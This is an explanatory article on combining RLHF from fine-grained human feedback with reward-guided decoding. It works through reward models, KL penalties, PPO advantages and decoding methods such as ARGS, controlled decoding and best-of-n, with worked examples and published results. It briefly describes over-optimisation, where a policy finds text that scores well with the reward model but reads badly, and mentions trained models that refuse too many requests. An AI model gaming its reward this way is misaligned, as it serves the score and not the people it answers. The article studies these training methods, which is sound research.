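# Combining guided decoding with reinforcement learning from fine-grained human feedback

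## What are the two methods, and why combine them?

A language model is a program that continues text, but its raw output often rambles, states falsehoods or gives offence. Developers can correct this by training the model on human judgments, most often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They can also leave the model unchanged and steer each output as the model produces it, which researchers call guided decoding, inference-time alignment or test-time alignment. Both methods usually rely on a second model that has learned from human judgments to score text. Either method works without the other, so developers need a reason to combine them.

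### Tokens, policies and decoding

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x and the tokens written so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. A decoding procedure picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model then computes a fresh set of probabilities. The probability of a complete output y is the product of these steps:

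p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

In reinforcement learning (RL), a policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action. A language model is a policy whose actions are tokens, so researchers call the model itself a "policy".

A decoding method chooses each token using these probabilities. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to its probability, while greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) points out that greedy decoding only approximates finding the most probable text. Suppose token A has probability 0.6 and token B has 0.4, and the best continuation has probability 0.5 after A but 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding takes A and ends with a text of probability 0.30, although starting with B would have given 0.36. Any method that chooses token by token runs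 this risk, including one that uses a scorer.

### From comparisons to RLHF

Few people can write down what makes an answer good, but most can say which of two answers they like better. A reward model turns such choices into a score. In the standard version, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out, developers take a language model and add a small layer that outputs a single number r for a prompt and answer. They then assume that the chance of a person preferring answer 1 to answer 2 depends only on the gap between the scores:

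P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Two answers with equal scores have an even chance of being preferred. Scores of 1.2 and 0.2 give the first answer a 73% chance. Training adjusts the model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Adding 5 to both scores doesn't change these probabilities, so a reward of 1.2 has no meaning on its own.

Classic RLHF has three steps. Developers first fine-tune the model on example answers, so that it responds to requests instead of continuing them. Next, they collect human comparisons and train the reward model on them. Finally, the policy answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an RL algorithm makes the tokens in high-scoring answers more probable and those in low-scoring answers less probable. The experiments relevant here usually use proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far each update can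 move the policy. Lambert notes that in 2026 RLHF is only one part of what developers do to a model after its initial training. They also use RL on tasks whose answers a program can check.

The reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgment, and a policy that pursues its score without restraint will sooner or later find text that scores well and reads badly. This is over-optimisation. Most developers guard against it by charging the policy for moving away from the model it started as, the base model. The quantity that training maximises is then

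expected reward − β · KL(policy ‖ base model)

where β sets the price. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For distributions P and Q it is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of P · ln(P/Q), and its unit is the nat.

Suppose the base model gives "yes" and "no" a probability of 0.5 each, and training moves them to 0.8 and 0.2. The divergence is 0.8 · ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19 nats. At 0.95 and 0.05 it is 0.49, and for a policy that always answers "yes" it is 0.69. If the base model instead gives "yes" only 0.01 and training raises it to 0.5, about as much probability has moved as in the "always yes" case, but the divergence is 1.61 nats, more than twice as large. The penalty is therefore largest for text that the base model would almost never have written. It also adds up over the length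 of the text. A divergence of 0.19 nats at each of 100 tokens totals about 19 nats, which reduces the reward by 1.9 points when β is 0.1.

### One method pays once, the other at every use

Guided decoding uses a scorer to influence which tokens or passages a model produces, without changing the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The simplest related method, best-of-n, generates n complete answers, scores them with a reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one. Finer versions adjust the probabilities of individual tokens as the model generates text. *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs* (Cao, Lu et al., 2024) describes the result as alignment in the output rather than in the model, and notes that it saves developers the computing that training would take but makes every user wait longer for an answer.

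Which method uses less computation depends on how many answers the model will generate. Suppose, for illustration, that RL training takes as much computation as generating a million ordinary answers, and that the alternative is best-of-8. Each guided answer then requires generating seven extra answers, ignoring the scoring, so RL uses less computation overall after about 143,000 answers. A popular product reaches that number quickly, while a research prototype may never reach it. A developer who uses both methods needs computation for both, though training may improve the drafts enough that fewer are needed.

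The two methods also differ in how easily their effects can be undone. RL changes the model's outputs on every prompt, including prompts unlike those in the training data. Lambert notes that some habits, such as refusing too many requests, are much harder to change in a model that has already been through this kind of training. A developer can quickly remove a decoding-time scorer, or strengthen it for one user and weaken it for another. Guided decoding also works when nobody can retrain the model, and *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) recommends it for weights that are frozen or inaccessible. However, anyone who runs the model without the scorer gets the old behaviour back.

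### One answer, three ways of scoring it

*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) opens with a question about the three most common gases in the Earth's atmosphere. The model's answer, lightly reworded, is "The Earth's atmosphere is a layer of gases held in place by gravity. Nitrogen is the most common. Oxygen comes second. Carbon dioxide comes third." The first sentence is true but irrelevant to the question. The second and third are correct and relevant. The last is false, because the third most common gas is argon.

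A holistic reward model gives the whole answer one score, say −0.35. RLHF assigns that number to the final token, so the score doesn't distinguish the sentence about nitrogen from the one about carbon dioxide. The model can still learn the difference over thousands of answers, because some will contain the sentence about gravity and others won't, but it learns slowly this way.

Wu and colleagues asked annotators to mark which part of an answer had which fault, and they trained a separate reward model for each kind of fault. One judges relevance, one judges factual accuracy, and a third judges whether the answer as a whole leaves anything out. The first two return +1 or −1 for each segment, and the researchers' default weights were 0.3 for relevance and 0.5 for accuracy. If each sentence counts as one segment (their relevance model in fact works on smaller pieces), correct verdicts on the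 gases answer would be:

| Sentence | Relevance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Layer of gases held by gravity | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| Nitrogen is the most common | +0.3 | +0.5 |
| Oxygen comes second | +0.3 | +0.5 |
| Carbon dioxide comes third | +0.3 | −0.5 |

The third model would add a low score at the end because argon is missing. Training assigns each penalty to the sentence that caused it, and PPO uses these separate rewards instead of the single −0.35.

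A decoding-time scorer could catch the same faults while the model is still writing the answer. For example, a decoder might draft several candidates for each next sentence and keep the one that scores highest. At the start, it could replace the gravity sentence with a draft that went straight to nitrogen. At the end, it could keep "Argon comes third" if one of the drafts said so, but if every draft named carbon dioxide, there would be no correct draft to choose. Even when this method works, the model is as likely as before to write "carbon dioxide" the next time someone asks.

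Unfinished text is also hard to score because an error may not have appeared yet. The words "The third most common is", for example, could still lead to a true or a false statement. Reward models trained on whole answers are generally a poor fit for such fragments, a criticism that *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) reports from earlier work on token-by-token guidance. The sentence-level models of Wu and colleagues were also trained on complete answers, and they read the whole answer when judging any part of it. They still look better suited to guidance, since a decoder could call them each time a sentence ends.

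### The question Wu and colleagues left open

Wu and colleagues write that methods using a reward model to guide generation at inference time "can complement our work", which improves the model during training. They do not explain how, but their questions for future work include how approaches other than RL, such as controlled generation at inference time, could complement training on fine-grained feedback.

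The experiments on fine-grained feedback include guided decoding only as a competing method. One task was to reduce toxic language in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, on prompts that tend to provoke it. For each prompt, the researchers scored the most toxic of four sampled continuations, then averaged these scores across prompts. GPT-2 scored 0.192. Two decoding-time methods, GeDi and DExperts, reduced this to 0.154 and 0.136, and RL with a reward after every sentence reduced it to 0.081. The decoding methods also reduced fluency more. Perplexity, which is lower when text is more predictable to a larger language model, rose from 9.58 to 24.78 with GeDi and 22.83 with DExperts, but only to 9.77 with RL.

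RL training probably does produce more fluent text, but the toxicity comparison somewhat favours it because Perspective, the detector that graded the outputs, also supplied the reward. GeDi and DExperts steer with their own language models instead. Nobody ran either of them on top of the RL-trained model, so the results don't answer the researchers' own question.

Almost no published experiment applies guided decoding to a policy trained with the fine-grained reward models of Wu and colleagues (2023). Papers as recent as *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) still treat RLHF and inference-time methods as separate categories. The nearest evidence comes from reward models that score the steps of a mathematical solution, from holistic reward models, and from value models, which predict the reward still to come from an unfinished text. *Simultaneous Multi-objective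 Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2025) does combine training and decoding using a step-level scorer, but its training uses direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of answers without an RL stage.

### Complementary or redundant?

Reinforcement learning and guided decoding should help each other because they act at different stages. Training changes what the policy tends to write, while decoding checks its output during generation. If training has cut false sentences to one in ten, users still see that one in ten without guided decoding. If a decoder drafts each sentence twice independently, and the scorer always picks a true draft when there is one, a false sentence gets through only one time in a hundred. Training also helps the decoder, because the scorer can only choose among the drafts it gets, and a better policy produces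 better drafts.

That arithmetic assumes that the drafts go wrong independently and that the scorer never misjudges a draft. The second assumption is more doubtful. If the decoder uses the same reward model that supplied the training signal, the policy has already been trained to avoid the errors that model penalizes. The remaining errors will tend to be ones the reward model fails to detect, and it will fail to detect them again during decoding.

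Another, more formal reason to expect redundancy is that *Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner* (2025) presents RLHF and test-time alignment as two ways to raise the reward while staying close to the base model. If so, a decoder on top of an RL-trained policy solves a problem that training has already solved. It might still raise the score, because the penalty β deliberately limits how far training moves the policy from the base model. But a developer could get the same gain by training with a lower β, with no extra computation per answer.

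Whether adding guided decoding to reinforcement learning helps depends on what information the decoder's scorer uses. Reusing the training reward during decoding does little more than strengthen its effect. A scorer is more likely to help if it uses information that training did not put into the weights, perhaps because it scores smaller pieces of text, detects a different fault, or reflects what a particular user wants.

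## How does reinforcement learning from fine-grained feedback work?

Wu and colleagues tested their method mainly on long-form question answering, in which a model uses several Wikipedia passages to write a paragraph answering a question. They trained reward models on human annotations of such paragraphs and used a formula to turn the models' outputs into a reward for each token.

### From marked spans to reward models

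The dataset, QA-Feedback, has 3,853 questions for training, 500 for development and 948 for testing. The researchers first fine-tuned T5-large, a fairly small language model from Google, on 1,000 human-written answers. This supervised model was the base model, and it wrote one answer to each of the other 2,853 training questions. Fifteen crowd workers who had passed a qualification test then marked the faults in those answers.

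Relevance faults were spans of text that were off topic, repetitive or incoherent. Factual faults were claims that the passages contradicted or did not support. Completeness faults were missing information, which workers could attribute only to the answer as a whole. Workers checked for factual faults only where they had found no relevance fault, which partly explains why 76% of the marked spans concerned relevance. They also rewrote each answer to correct it.

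Two workers annotated the same 300 answers and seldom marked exactly the same words. However, they agreed 83% of the time on whether a sub-sentence (a piece of a sentence between commas or semicolons) had a relevance fault, 92% of the time on whether a sentence had a factual fault, and 85% of the time on whether an answer was complete. The researchers therefore chose to score relevance per sub-sentence, factuality per sentence and completeness per answer. Nothing suggests that these units are also the best size for training.

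Fine-grained annotation took about six minutes and cost about $1.65 per question. Ordinary preference feedback, in which the same workers compared four answers in pairs, took just as long because long answers with different faults are slow to compare. Writing a good answer from scratch takes about 15 minutes.

Each reward model is a copy of Longformer, a language model that takes long texts as input but does not generate text. For relevance and factuality, the researchers put a marker before every segment and trained the model to output "error" or "no error" at that marker. The factuality model also takes the Wikipedia passages as input. The completeness model gives a whole answer one score and learns from pairs of answers, as a standard reward model does. The researchers, rather than workers, ranked the answers in each pair by how well the passage sentences each answer drew on matched those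 used in the worker's corrected version.

All of these models make many mistakes. On the development questions, the relevance model classified 69.6% of sub-sentences correctly and the factuality model 77.8% of sentences. About 68% of the sentences in the factuality model's training data had no error, so a model that always answered "no error" would be right about 68% of the time on similar text. The completeness model picked the more complete of two answers 70.9% of the time. A holistic reward model, which the researchers trained on the workers' overall preferences, picked the preferred answer only 57.2% of the time, while chance would give 50%. The researchers read a sample of the factuality model's mistakes and found that many were on sentences that paraphrased the passages instead of copying them. The relevance model made mistakes on background information, which some workers had accepted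 and others had marked as irrelevant.

### The reward for each token

The reward for the token at position t is

rₜ = Σₖ Σⱼ 1[t = T(k, j)] · wₖ · Rₖ(x, y, j) − β · ln( p(aₜ | sₜ) / p₀(aₜ | sₜ) )

Here k runs over the three reward models and j over the segments that model k scores. T(k, j) is the position of the last token in segment j, and the bracket 1[…] equals 1 when the condition inside it is true and 0 otherwise. Each reward model therefore contributes only at the last token of each segment it scores, where its output Rₖ is multiplied by the weight wₖ. The last term is the KL penalty, which is applied at every token. In it, aₜ is the token, sₜ is the prompt plus the text so far, p is the policy and p₀ is the base model. The researchers set β to 0.3 for this task.

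Their own illustration is a question about whether water boils quicker at high altitudes, which the model answers in two sentences. The first, "It takes longer for water to boil at high altitudes", is false. The second begins "The reason is" and correctly states that the boiling point is lower there. Neither contains a comma, so each counts as one sub-sentence. With weights of 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness, and a completeness score of 1, the rewards are:

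| Last token of | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It takes longer …" | +0.3 | −0.5 | | −0.2 |
| "The reason is …" | +0.3 | +0.5 | +0.3 | +1.1 |

Every other token gets only the KL term. If training has doubled the probability of the word "longer" at its position, sampling that word lowers the reward by 0.3 · ln 2, or about 0.21, which is as much as the false sentence loses in total. If training has halved the word's probability, sampling it raises the reward by about 0.21.

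PPO doesn't use these rewards directly. It also trains a value model V to predict the reward still to come. Each token's advantage measures how much better things went than the value model predicted:

Aₜ = δₜ + γλ · δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² · δₜ₊₂ + …, where δₜ = rₜ + γ · V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

The constants γ and λ, both at most 1, control how quickly the influence of later events fades. In the water answer, suppose each sentence is one step, γ and λ are 1, the KL term is ignored, and V predicts 1.0 at the start and 0.8 after the first sentence. The false sentence then has an advantage of −0.2 + 1.1 − 1.0 = −0.1, and the true one has 1.1 − 0.8 = +0.3. PPO therefore makes the false sentence less probable and the true one more probable.

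If a single holistic score of −0.35 on the last token replaced these rewards, and V predicted −0.2 throughout, both sentences would have an advantage of −0.15, so PPO would discourage the true one as much as the false one. A better value model that lowered its prediction to −0.4 after the false sentence would give the true sentence an advantage of +0.05, but it would have to learn which sentences are bad from final scores alone.

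In the researchers' search, λ = 0.95 worked best for fine-grained rewards and λ = 0.99 for the holistic preference reward, which fits this account. If γ is 1, a prediction error at the end of an answer reaches a token 50 positions earlier with 8% of its strength when λ is 0.95, and with 61% when λ is 0.99. The holistic reward arrives only at the end of the answer, so it needs the higher λ to have enough effect on earlier tokens.

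PPO then raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers it for the rest. The objective stops rewarding an update once it has moved a token's probability in the desired direction by more than a set fraction. The value model is trained to predict the observed rewards, while the reward models stay fixed. Training on 80,000 sampled answers took about 15 hours on two GPUs. Using three reward models instead of one added only about 1% to the training time.

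### Results on QA-Feedback

The researchers compared their policy with the supervised model it started from and with a policy that they trained by ordinary RLHF on the workers' preferences. They also fine-tuned T5-large on human-written answers to all the training questions. On the test questions, the average scores over three training runs were:

| Model | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Rouge |
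|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, 1,000 answers | 0.513 | 0.749 | −0.053 | 48.96 |
| Supervised, all answers | 0.508 | 0.756 | 0.044 | 49.63 |
| Preference RLHF | 0.482 | 0.781 | 0.101 | 49.84 |
| Fine-grained RLHF | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 | 49.93 |

The relevance and factuality columns give the share of segments that the reward model classified as error-free, and Rouge measures word overlap with a human-written answer. Fine-grained training improved factuality most and did not change relevance. Preference RLHF reduced relevance compared with the model it started from.

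These automatic scores are biased towards the fine-grained policy, because the models that produced them also supplied its training reward. Human judgments on 200 test questions are a fairer test. Workers found fewer factual errors in its answers than in those of the other models. On completeness, they preferred it to preference RLHF in 19.5% of cases, preferred preference RLHF in 9.5%, and judged the rest ties. On overall quality, they rated it better in 30.5% of cases and worse in 24.5%, or 61 wins to 49, a difference that could easily be due to chance. There is therefore good evidence that fine-grained feedback reduces particular faults, but only weak evidence that people like the answers better overall.

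The comparison also changes how often rewards arrive, what they measure and how people gave the feedback, all at once. The detoxification task isolates the effect of reward frequency because the same toxicity detector supplied the reward in both conditions. Rewarding each sentence reduced toxicity to 0.081, compared with 0.130 for one reward per text.

### Rewards that compete

The three reward models pull the policy in different directions. Factuality rose steadily during training, but relevance rose for about 250 steps and then fell, while completeness fell and then rose. When the researchers removed one reward model at a time, the quality that it had measured got worse in each case, and on the development questions the answers changed character:

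- Without the relevance reward, answers grew 76% longer as the policy copied large parts of the passages. The relevance score fell from 0.516 to 0.249, while completeness rose from 0.266 to 0.742.
- Without the factuality reward, answers became 23% shorter. The policy tended to answer directly without consulting the passages, and it made up many facts. Factuality fell from 0.825 to 0.640, and relevance rose to 0.716.
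- Without the completeness reward, the damage was milder. The answers stayed concise and mostly factual but left out relevant information, and completeness fell to 0.123.

Much of this follows from the formula, which adds up rewards over segments. Without the relevance reward, every true sentence earns 0.5 even if it is irrelevant, and copying a passage is the safest way to write true sentences. Without the factuality reward, a false sentence on the topic earns as much as a true one. The completeness reward is given only once per answer, so removing it changes less.

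The same arithmetic makes the relevance weight a control on length. The researchers trained three policies with relevance weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 and kept the other weights fixed. Consider a true sentence of two sub-sentences, both off topic. It earns 0.5 for factuality and loses the relevance weight twice, so adding it costs the policy 0.3 at the highest weight, costs 0.1 at the middle one and gains 0.1 at the lowest. Test results followed the same pattern:

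| Relevance weight | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Length compared with 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 ("short") | 0.637 | 0.760 | −0.231 | −24% |
| 0.3 ("medium") | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 | |
| 0.2 ("long") | 0.425 | 0.860 | 0.241 | +11% |

No setting is best on every measure, and which is preferable depends on the reader. Asked when France joined the American Revolution, the short model stopped after describing French, Spanish and Dutch aid, while the other two went on to Britain's declaration of war. Each behaviour needed its own training run, and each policy keeps the balance set by its reward weights.

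### What replaced human span labels

Few later projects collect annotations like those in QA-Feedback. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, argues that such annotation is too labour-intensive to supply the volume of data that modern training uses. He describes two alternatives. One is to have a stronger language model edit or criticise answers, then convert its edits into rewards. The other is to train a reward model to score parts of a text from labels on the whole text.

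Mathematics suited the second alternative because a program can check the final answer. Process reward models, which score each step of a solution, at first relied on human labels. *STEPWISER* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) instead had the policy finish each partial solution 16 times and counted how many attempts reached the right answer. The labels that worked best depend on how a step changes this success rate. A step that raises it from 10% to 50% is good, and one that sharply lowers it is probably a mistake. These labels were used to train a judge that reasons in writing before it gives a verdict. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution, the judge scored 61.9, against 39.7 for a plain classifier trained on the same labels. Labelling 40,000 problems this way took about 14 days on eight GPUs.

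The policy itself improved less. Xiong and colleagues used the judge's scores to choose which of the policy's own correct solutions to fine-tune it on, rather than as an RL reward. This raised its average accuracy on two sets of problems from 60.1% to 63.0%. Choosing solutions by their final answers alone gave 60.9%.

*GraphPO* (2026) uses step rewards in RL without a process reward model. During training, the policy generates several continuations from each partial solution, and the algorithm scores the partial solution by the share of continuations that end correctly. A step's reward is the change in that share, with a deduction if the step adds little new content. If two of eight continuations succeed before a step and six of eight after it, its reward is 0.5 before the deduction. The algorithm also pools results from partial solutions that have reached similar points. A 7-billion-parameter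 model averaged 40.9% over five benchmarks in mathematics, science and coding, against 32.3% with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used RL algorithm that here received only the final result. Part of the gain probably comes from exploring more solutions and from a separate bonus for short ones. Neither project learns from human judgment, and counting successful attempts would not show whether a sentence about gravity is relevant.

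In ordinary preference data, a person chooses between two whole answers. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) reviews attempts to divide a reward model's single score among the tokens. One used the reward model's attention weights, which show how strongly it draws on each token but may not show which tokens caused the score. Another used Shapley values, a method from game theory that credits each token with its average contribution to the score, so any noise in the score also affects the credits.

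Nikulkov changes the reward model's training instead. Standard training uses only the score at the final token, and the scores at earlier tokens are close to noise. Standard reward models that read only the first half of two answers picked the better one between 48% and 60% of the time. Nikulkov added two terms to the training objective. One pulls each token's score towards the final score, and the other pulls it towards the next token's score. The score at any point then approximates the expected final reward given the text so far. In the largest model, accuracy at the halfway point rose from 60.1% to 88.9%, with no loss of accuracy on full answers. In a list of Fibonacci numbers with 10 in place of 8, the score dropped sharply at the 10.

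PPO's value model also predicts an expected final reward, so one network can serve as both reward model and value model. Sharing the network reduced peak GPU memory by 27% and the time per training step by 19%, while the policy scored about as well on the reward model. The policy still received its reward at the last token, however, and Nikulkov leaves training on the token-level scores to future work. Step labels also still carry more information. On ProcessBench, a version of his model for mathematics scored 44.9, against 78.3 for a much larger process reward model trained on labelled steps.

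Rubrics keep the separate categories of fine-grained feedback but usually don't score each segment of an answer separately. A rubric is a list of explicit criteria, which can grade either the final answer or each step (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*). In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each question. A second model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weight of those criteria divided by the total weight. An answer that meets an essential criterion (weight 1.0), misses an important one (0.7) and avoids a common pitfall (0.9) gets a reward of 1.9/2.6, or 0.73. In a variant that did better overall, the second model reads the rubric and gives the answer a single rating.

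With that variant as the reward for GRPO, a small model scored 35.9% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Training on the physicians' rubrics instead gave 34.8%, and training with a judge that had no rubric gave 23.9%. The rubrics do not account for all of the 12-point gain over the judge with no rubric, because the model that wrote them could see a reference answer. A judge that saw the reference answer but no rubric gave 31.7%, and rubrics that a model wrote without seeing the reference answer gave 32.0%. HealthBench also grades by rubric, which favors a policy trained on rubrics.

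Fine-grained feedback can also be used without a reward model or RL. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) had annotators mark the parts of an answer they liked or disliked and give reasons, which took only 9% longer than choosing between two answers. A language model then rewrote the disliked parts one at a time, and each new version was paired with the previous one as the better answer. Training on these pairs produced a policy with an Elo rating of 1634 from human judges, compared with 1465 for the same base model trained on ordinary choices between two answers. That gap implies winning about 73% of direct comparisons, but with only 263 comparisons across seven models, the true gap could be close to zero.

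Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, train the reward model on annotators' reasons as well as their choices. The model lists its reasons before choosing between two answers, and during training it earns a reward only when it makes the same choice as the annotators and gives some of their reasons. A policy trained with this reward model scored 69.1% on creative writing prompts, compared with 62.0% when the reward model had learned from the choices alone. They also tested whether language models could supply the reasons in place of people, but the strongest of 19 recent models gave only about 40% of the reasons that human experts gave.

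## How does guided decoding use human feedback without retraining?

The human comparisons, ratings and marked spans used to train a reward model can also guide decoding without changing the policy's weights. The decoder needs a score for each candidate continuation and a rule for choosing among candidates based on those scores. Some methods score single tokens, and others score passages of a few dozen tokens or whole answers. The size of the candidate affects how well a method works.

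### Reweighting one token at a time

Most token-level methods use some version of one formula. Let x be the prompt, y the text so far and z a candidate for the next token. The decoder samples z with probability

p′(z | x, y) ∝ p(z | x, y) · exp(λ · V(x, y, z))

Here p is the base model's probability, V is the predicted reward of the finished answer if the text continues with z, and λ sets the strength of the guidance. The sign ∝ means the decoder divides the products by their sum so that the new probabilities add up to 1. Researchers call this reweighting a tilt.

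Suppose a model answering the question about atmospheric gases has written "The third most common is", and only three tokens can follow. V is +1 if the token leads to a true sentence and −1 if it leads to a false one.

| Next token | Base probability | V | After tilt, λ = 0.5 | After tilt, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| carbon | 0.600 | −1 | 0.396 | 0.206 |
| argon | 0.300 | +1 | 0.538 | 0.760 |
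| water | 0.100 | −1 | 0.066 | 0.034 |

At λ = 1, the tilted distribution has a KL divergence of 0.45 nats from the base model's at this token. Adding the same constant to every V would not change the tilted distribution, because only the differences between values matter. The result still depends heavily on the base model's probabilities. If the base model had given "argon" a probability of 0.001, the same tilt would have raised that to only about 0.007.

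Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024) proved in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* that the formula gives the best possible trade-off, at each token, between expected reward and KL divergence from the base model, provided V is the average reward of the finished answers that the base model would go on to write. RLHF makes the same kind of trade-off over whole answers, with 1/β in the role of λ. Mudgal and colleagues note that their token-by-token version is more restrictive.

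The older methods steer towards an attribute, such as non-toxicity, instead of a general reward. FUDGE trains a classifier to estimate the probability that an unfinished text will have the attribute once it is finished. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a token given the attribute is proportional to its base probability times the classifier's estimate. This is the formula above with λ = 1 and the logarithm of the estimate as V.

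GeDi and DExperts guide decoding with small language models, one for desirable text and one for undesirable text. DExperts multiplies each token's base probability by the ratio of the desirable model's probability to the undesirable model's, raised to a power. If the desirable model gives an insult a probability of 0.02 and the undesirable model gives it 0.08, a power of 1 cuts the insult's weight to a quarter. GeDi applies Bayes' rule to its two models to estimate whether the text is becoming desirable or undesirable. Both methods score every token in the vocabulary at once, because a language model already computes a probability for each possible next token.

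*Reward-Augmented Decoding* (Deng and Raffel, 2023) uses a reward model instead. For detoxification, this model is GPT-2 small, trained on two million online comments that people had rated for toxicity. It was trained to predict a comment's final rating after every token, with later tokens counting more. During decoding, the method appends each of the k most probable next tokens to the text, scores the k results with the reward model, and tilts the token probabilities toward higher scores.

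Their reward model processes text only from left to right, so it can store its earlier computations and process only the new token each time. For 20 candidates at each of 100 positions, it processes 2,000 tokens, compared with about 101,000 if it started afresh each time. The remaining overhead depends on the relative size of the two models. Guidance from GPT-2 small raised the compute needed to run GPT-2 large to 3.4 times its usual level, but added only 3% for LLaMA 65B, a much larger model from Meta.

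*ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) uses an ordinary reward model, without the special training. For each of the language model's k most likely next tokens, it computes the reward of the text so far, including that token, multiplies it by a weight w, and adds the result to the language model's score. The greedy version then picks the token with the highest total. On HH-RLHF, a public set of dialogues in which crowd workers chose the more helpful and harmless of two answers, the average reward was 19.56% higher than with greedy decoding. Raising w increased the average reward up to a point, then lowered it.

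On 300 prompts, GPT-4 rated the guided answers at least as good as the greedy ones 64.33% of the time. Against ordinary top-k sampling the figure was 54.33%, so GPT-4 judged the guided answers worse in nearly half of those comparisons. On another dataset, ARGS reached an average reward of 5.98, against 5.88 for a policy trained by PPO. The same reward model was used to guide ARGS, train the PPO policy and score both, so this result shows that decoding can raise a given score about as far as training can, but it is weak evidence about the quality of the answers.

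### Scoring text that isn't finished

A weakness of ARGS is that it scores partial answers with an ordinary reward model, and Nikulkov found that such models do little better than chance when given only half an answer.

Training the reward model on shortened answers is a possible repair, but it can steer the decoder away from the best answer. This method cuts both answers in each comparison to the same length and trains the model to rank the preferred answer's opening above the other's. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows the problem. Suppose opening A begins the best answer but also two poor ones, and an answer with opening B loses to the best answer but beats the two poor ones. The reward model then learns that B beats A two times in three, so the decoder avoids the opening that leads to the best answer.

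Controlled decoding, the method of Mudgal and colleagues, instead trains a separate prefix scorer to estimate V, which their theorem defines as the average final reward when the base model finishes the text. PPO's value model predicts the same kind of quantity, but for the policy being trained. Mudgal and colleagues propose two ways to train the scorer.

CD-FUDGE adapts the FUDGE method. The base model writes complete answers, the reward model scores them, and the scorer learns to predict that final score from every prefix of the answer. For example, if the base model finishes "The third most common is" ten times, correctly in three cases (+1) and wrongly in seven (−1), the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average, −0.4. The score of any one answer is a noisy estimate of that average, because a good opening can still lead to a bad answer.

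CD-Q trains the scorer using its own next-step predictions. At the last token, the target is the actual reward. At every earlier token, the target is the average of the scorer's current predictions one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities. In the table above, that is 0.6 · (−1) + 0.3 · 1 + 0.1 · (−1), again −0.4, without sampling ten endings. CD-Q can therefore learn from answers that the base model did not write, although training still requires the base model's next-token probabilities.

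Both scorers were less accurate than the original reward model. On HH-RLHF test pairs, the reward model picked the human-preferred answer 70.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% for CD-Q and 62.9% for CD-FUDGE. These were finished answers, which should be easier to score than partial ones.

Rashid and colleagues also object to scoring a partial answer by the average score of its possible completions. In their example, opening A leads with equal probability to an answer that scores 6 or one that scores −6, so its average is 0. Opening B always leads to an answer that scores 4. Controlled decoding therefore ranks B higher, although the best answer begins with A. They argue that a partial answer should get the score of the best answer it can still become.

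The objection is partly right. If the decoder guides weakly and the base model generates most of the text, B is the better choice. The maximum is the right target only if the decoder can reliably find the good continuation later.

Their own scorer, FaRMA, trains towards the maximum. It alternates between the usual comparisons of finished answers and a second objective, which pulls the score of each prefix towards the highest score among its one-token extensions. FaRMA also scores all possible next tokens in a single call, where ARGS and controlled decoding need one call per candidate. On summaries of Reddit posts, with a 1-billion-parameter base model and 100 test prompts, a separate reward model gave these results:

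| Method | Average reward | Generation time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.98 | 2 |
| Controlled decoding | 1.15 | 29 |
| ARGS | 1.46 | 32 |
| FaRMA | 2.05 | 5 |
| PPO | 2.05 | 2 |
| DPO | 2.08 | 2 |

The standard errors are around 0.15, so the differences between FaRMA, PPO and DPO (direct preference optimization) are within the noise. The same is true on dialogues, where FaRMA scored 1.80 and PPO 1.92. FaRMA still requires training a scorer, which took 70 minutes on four GPUs for the summaries. PPO took 106 minutes on one faster GPU, on top of training a reward model.

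### Best-of-n and its price in KL divergence

Best-of-n avoids the problem of scoring unfinished answers, because the reward model scores only complete ones, the kind of text it was trained on. This method has no λ, so n alone controls the strength of the guidance.

To see how far best-of-n moves the output, rank all the answers that the base model could write by reward, and give each a position u from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere. The best of n draws lands at u with density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so the very best answers become n times as probable as before, and the poor ones almost vanish. Averaging the logarithm of that ratio over the winners gives

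KL(best-of-n ‖ base model) ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which many papers had used as an equality, is only an upper bound. They also proved that the selected answer beats a fresh answer from the base model at most n/(n + 1) of the time, as judged by the same reward model, because the fresh answer has a 1 in n + 1 chance of being the best of n + 1 independent answers.

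| n | KL bound (nats) | Highest possible win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 67% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
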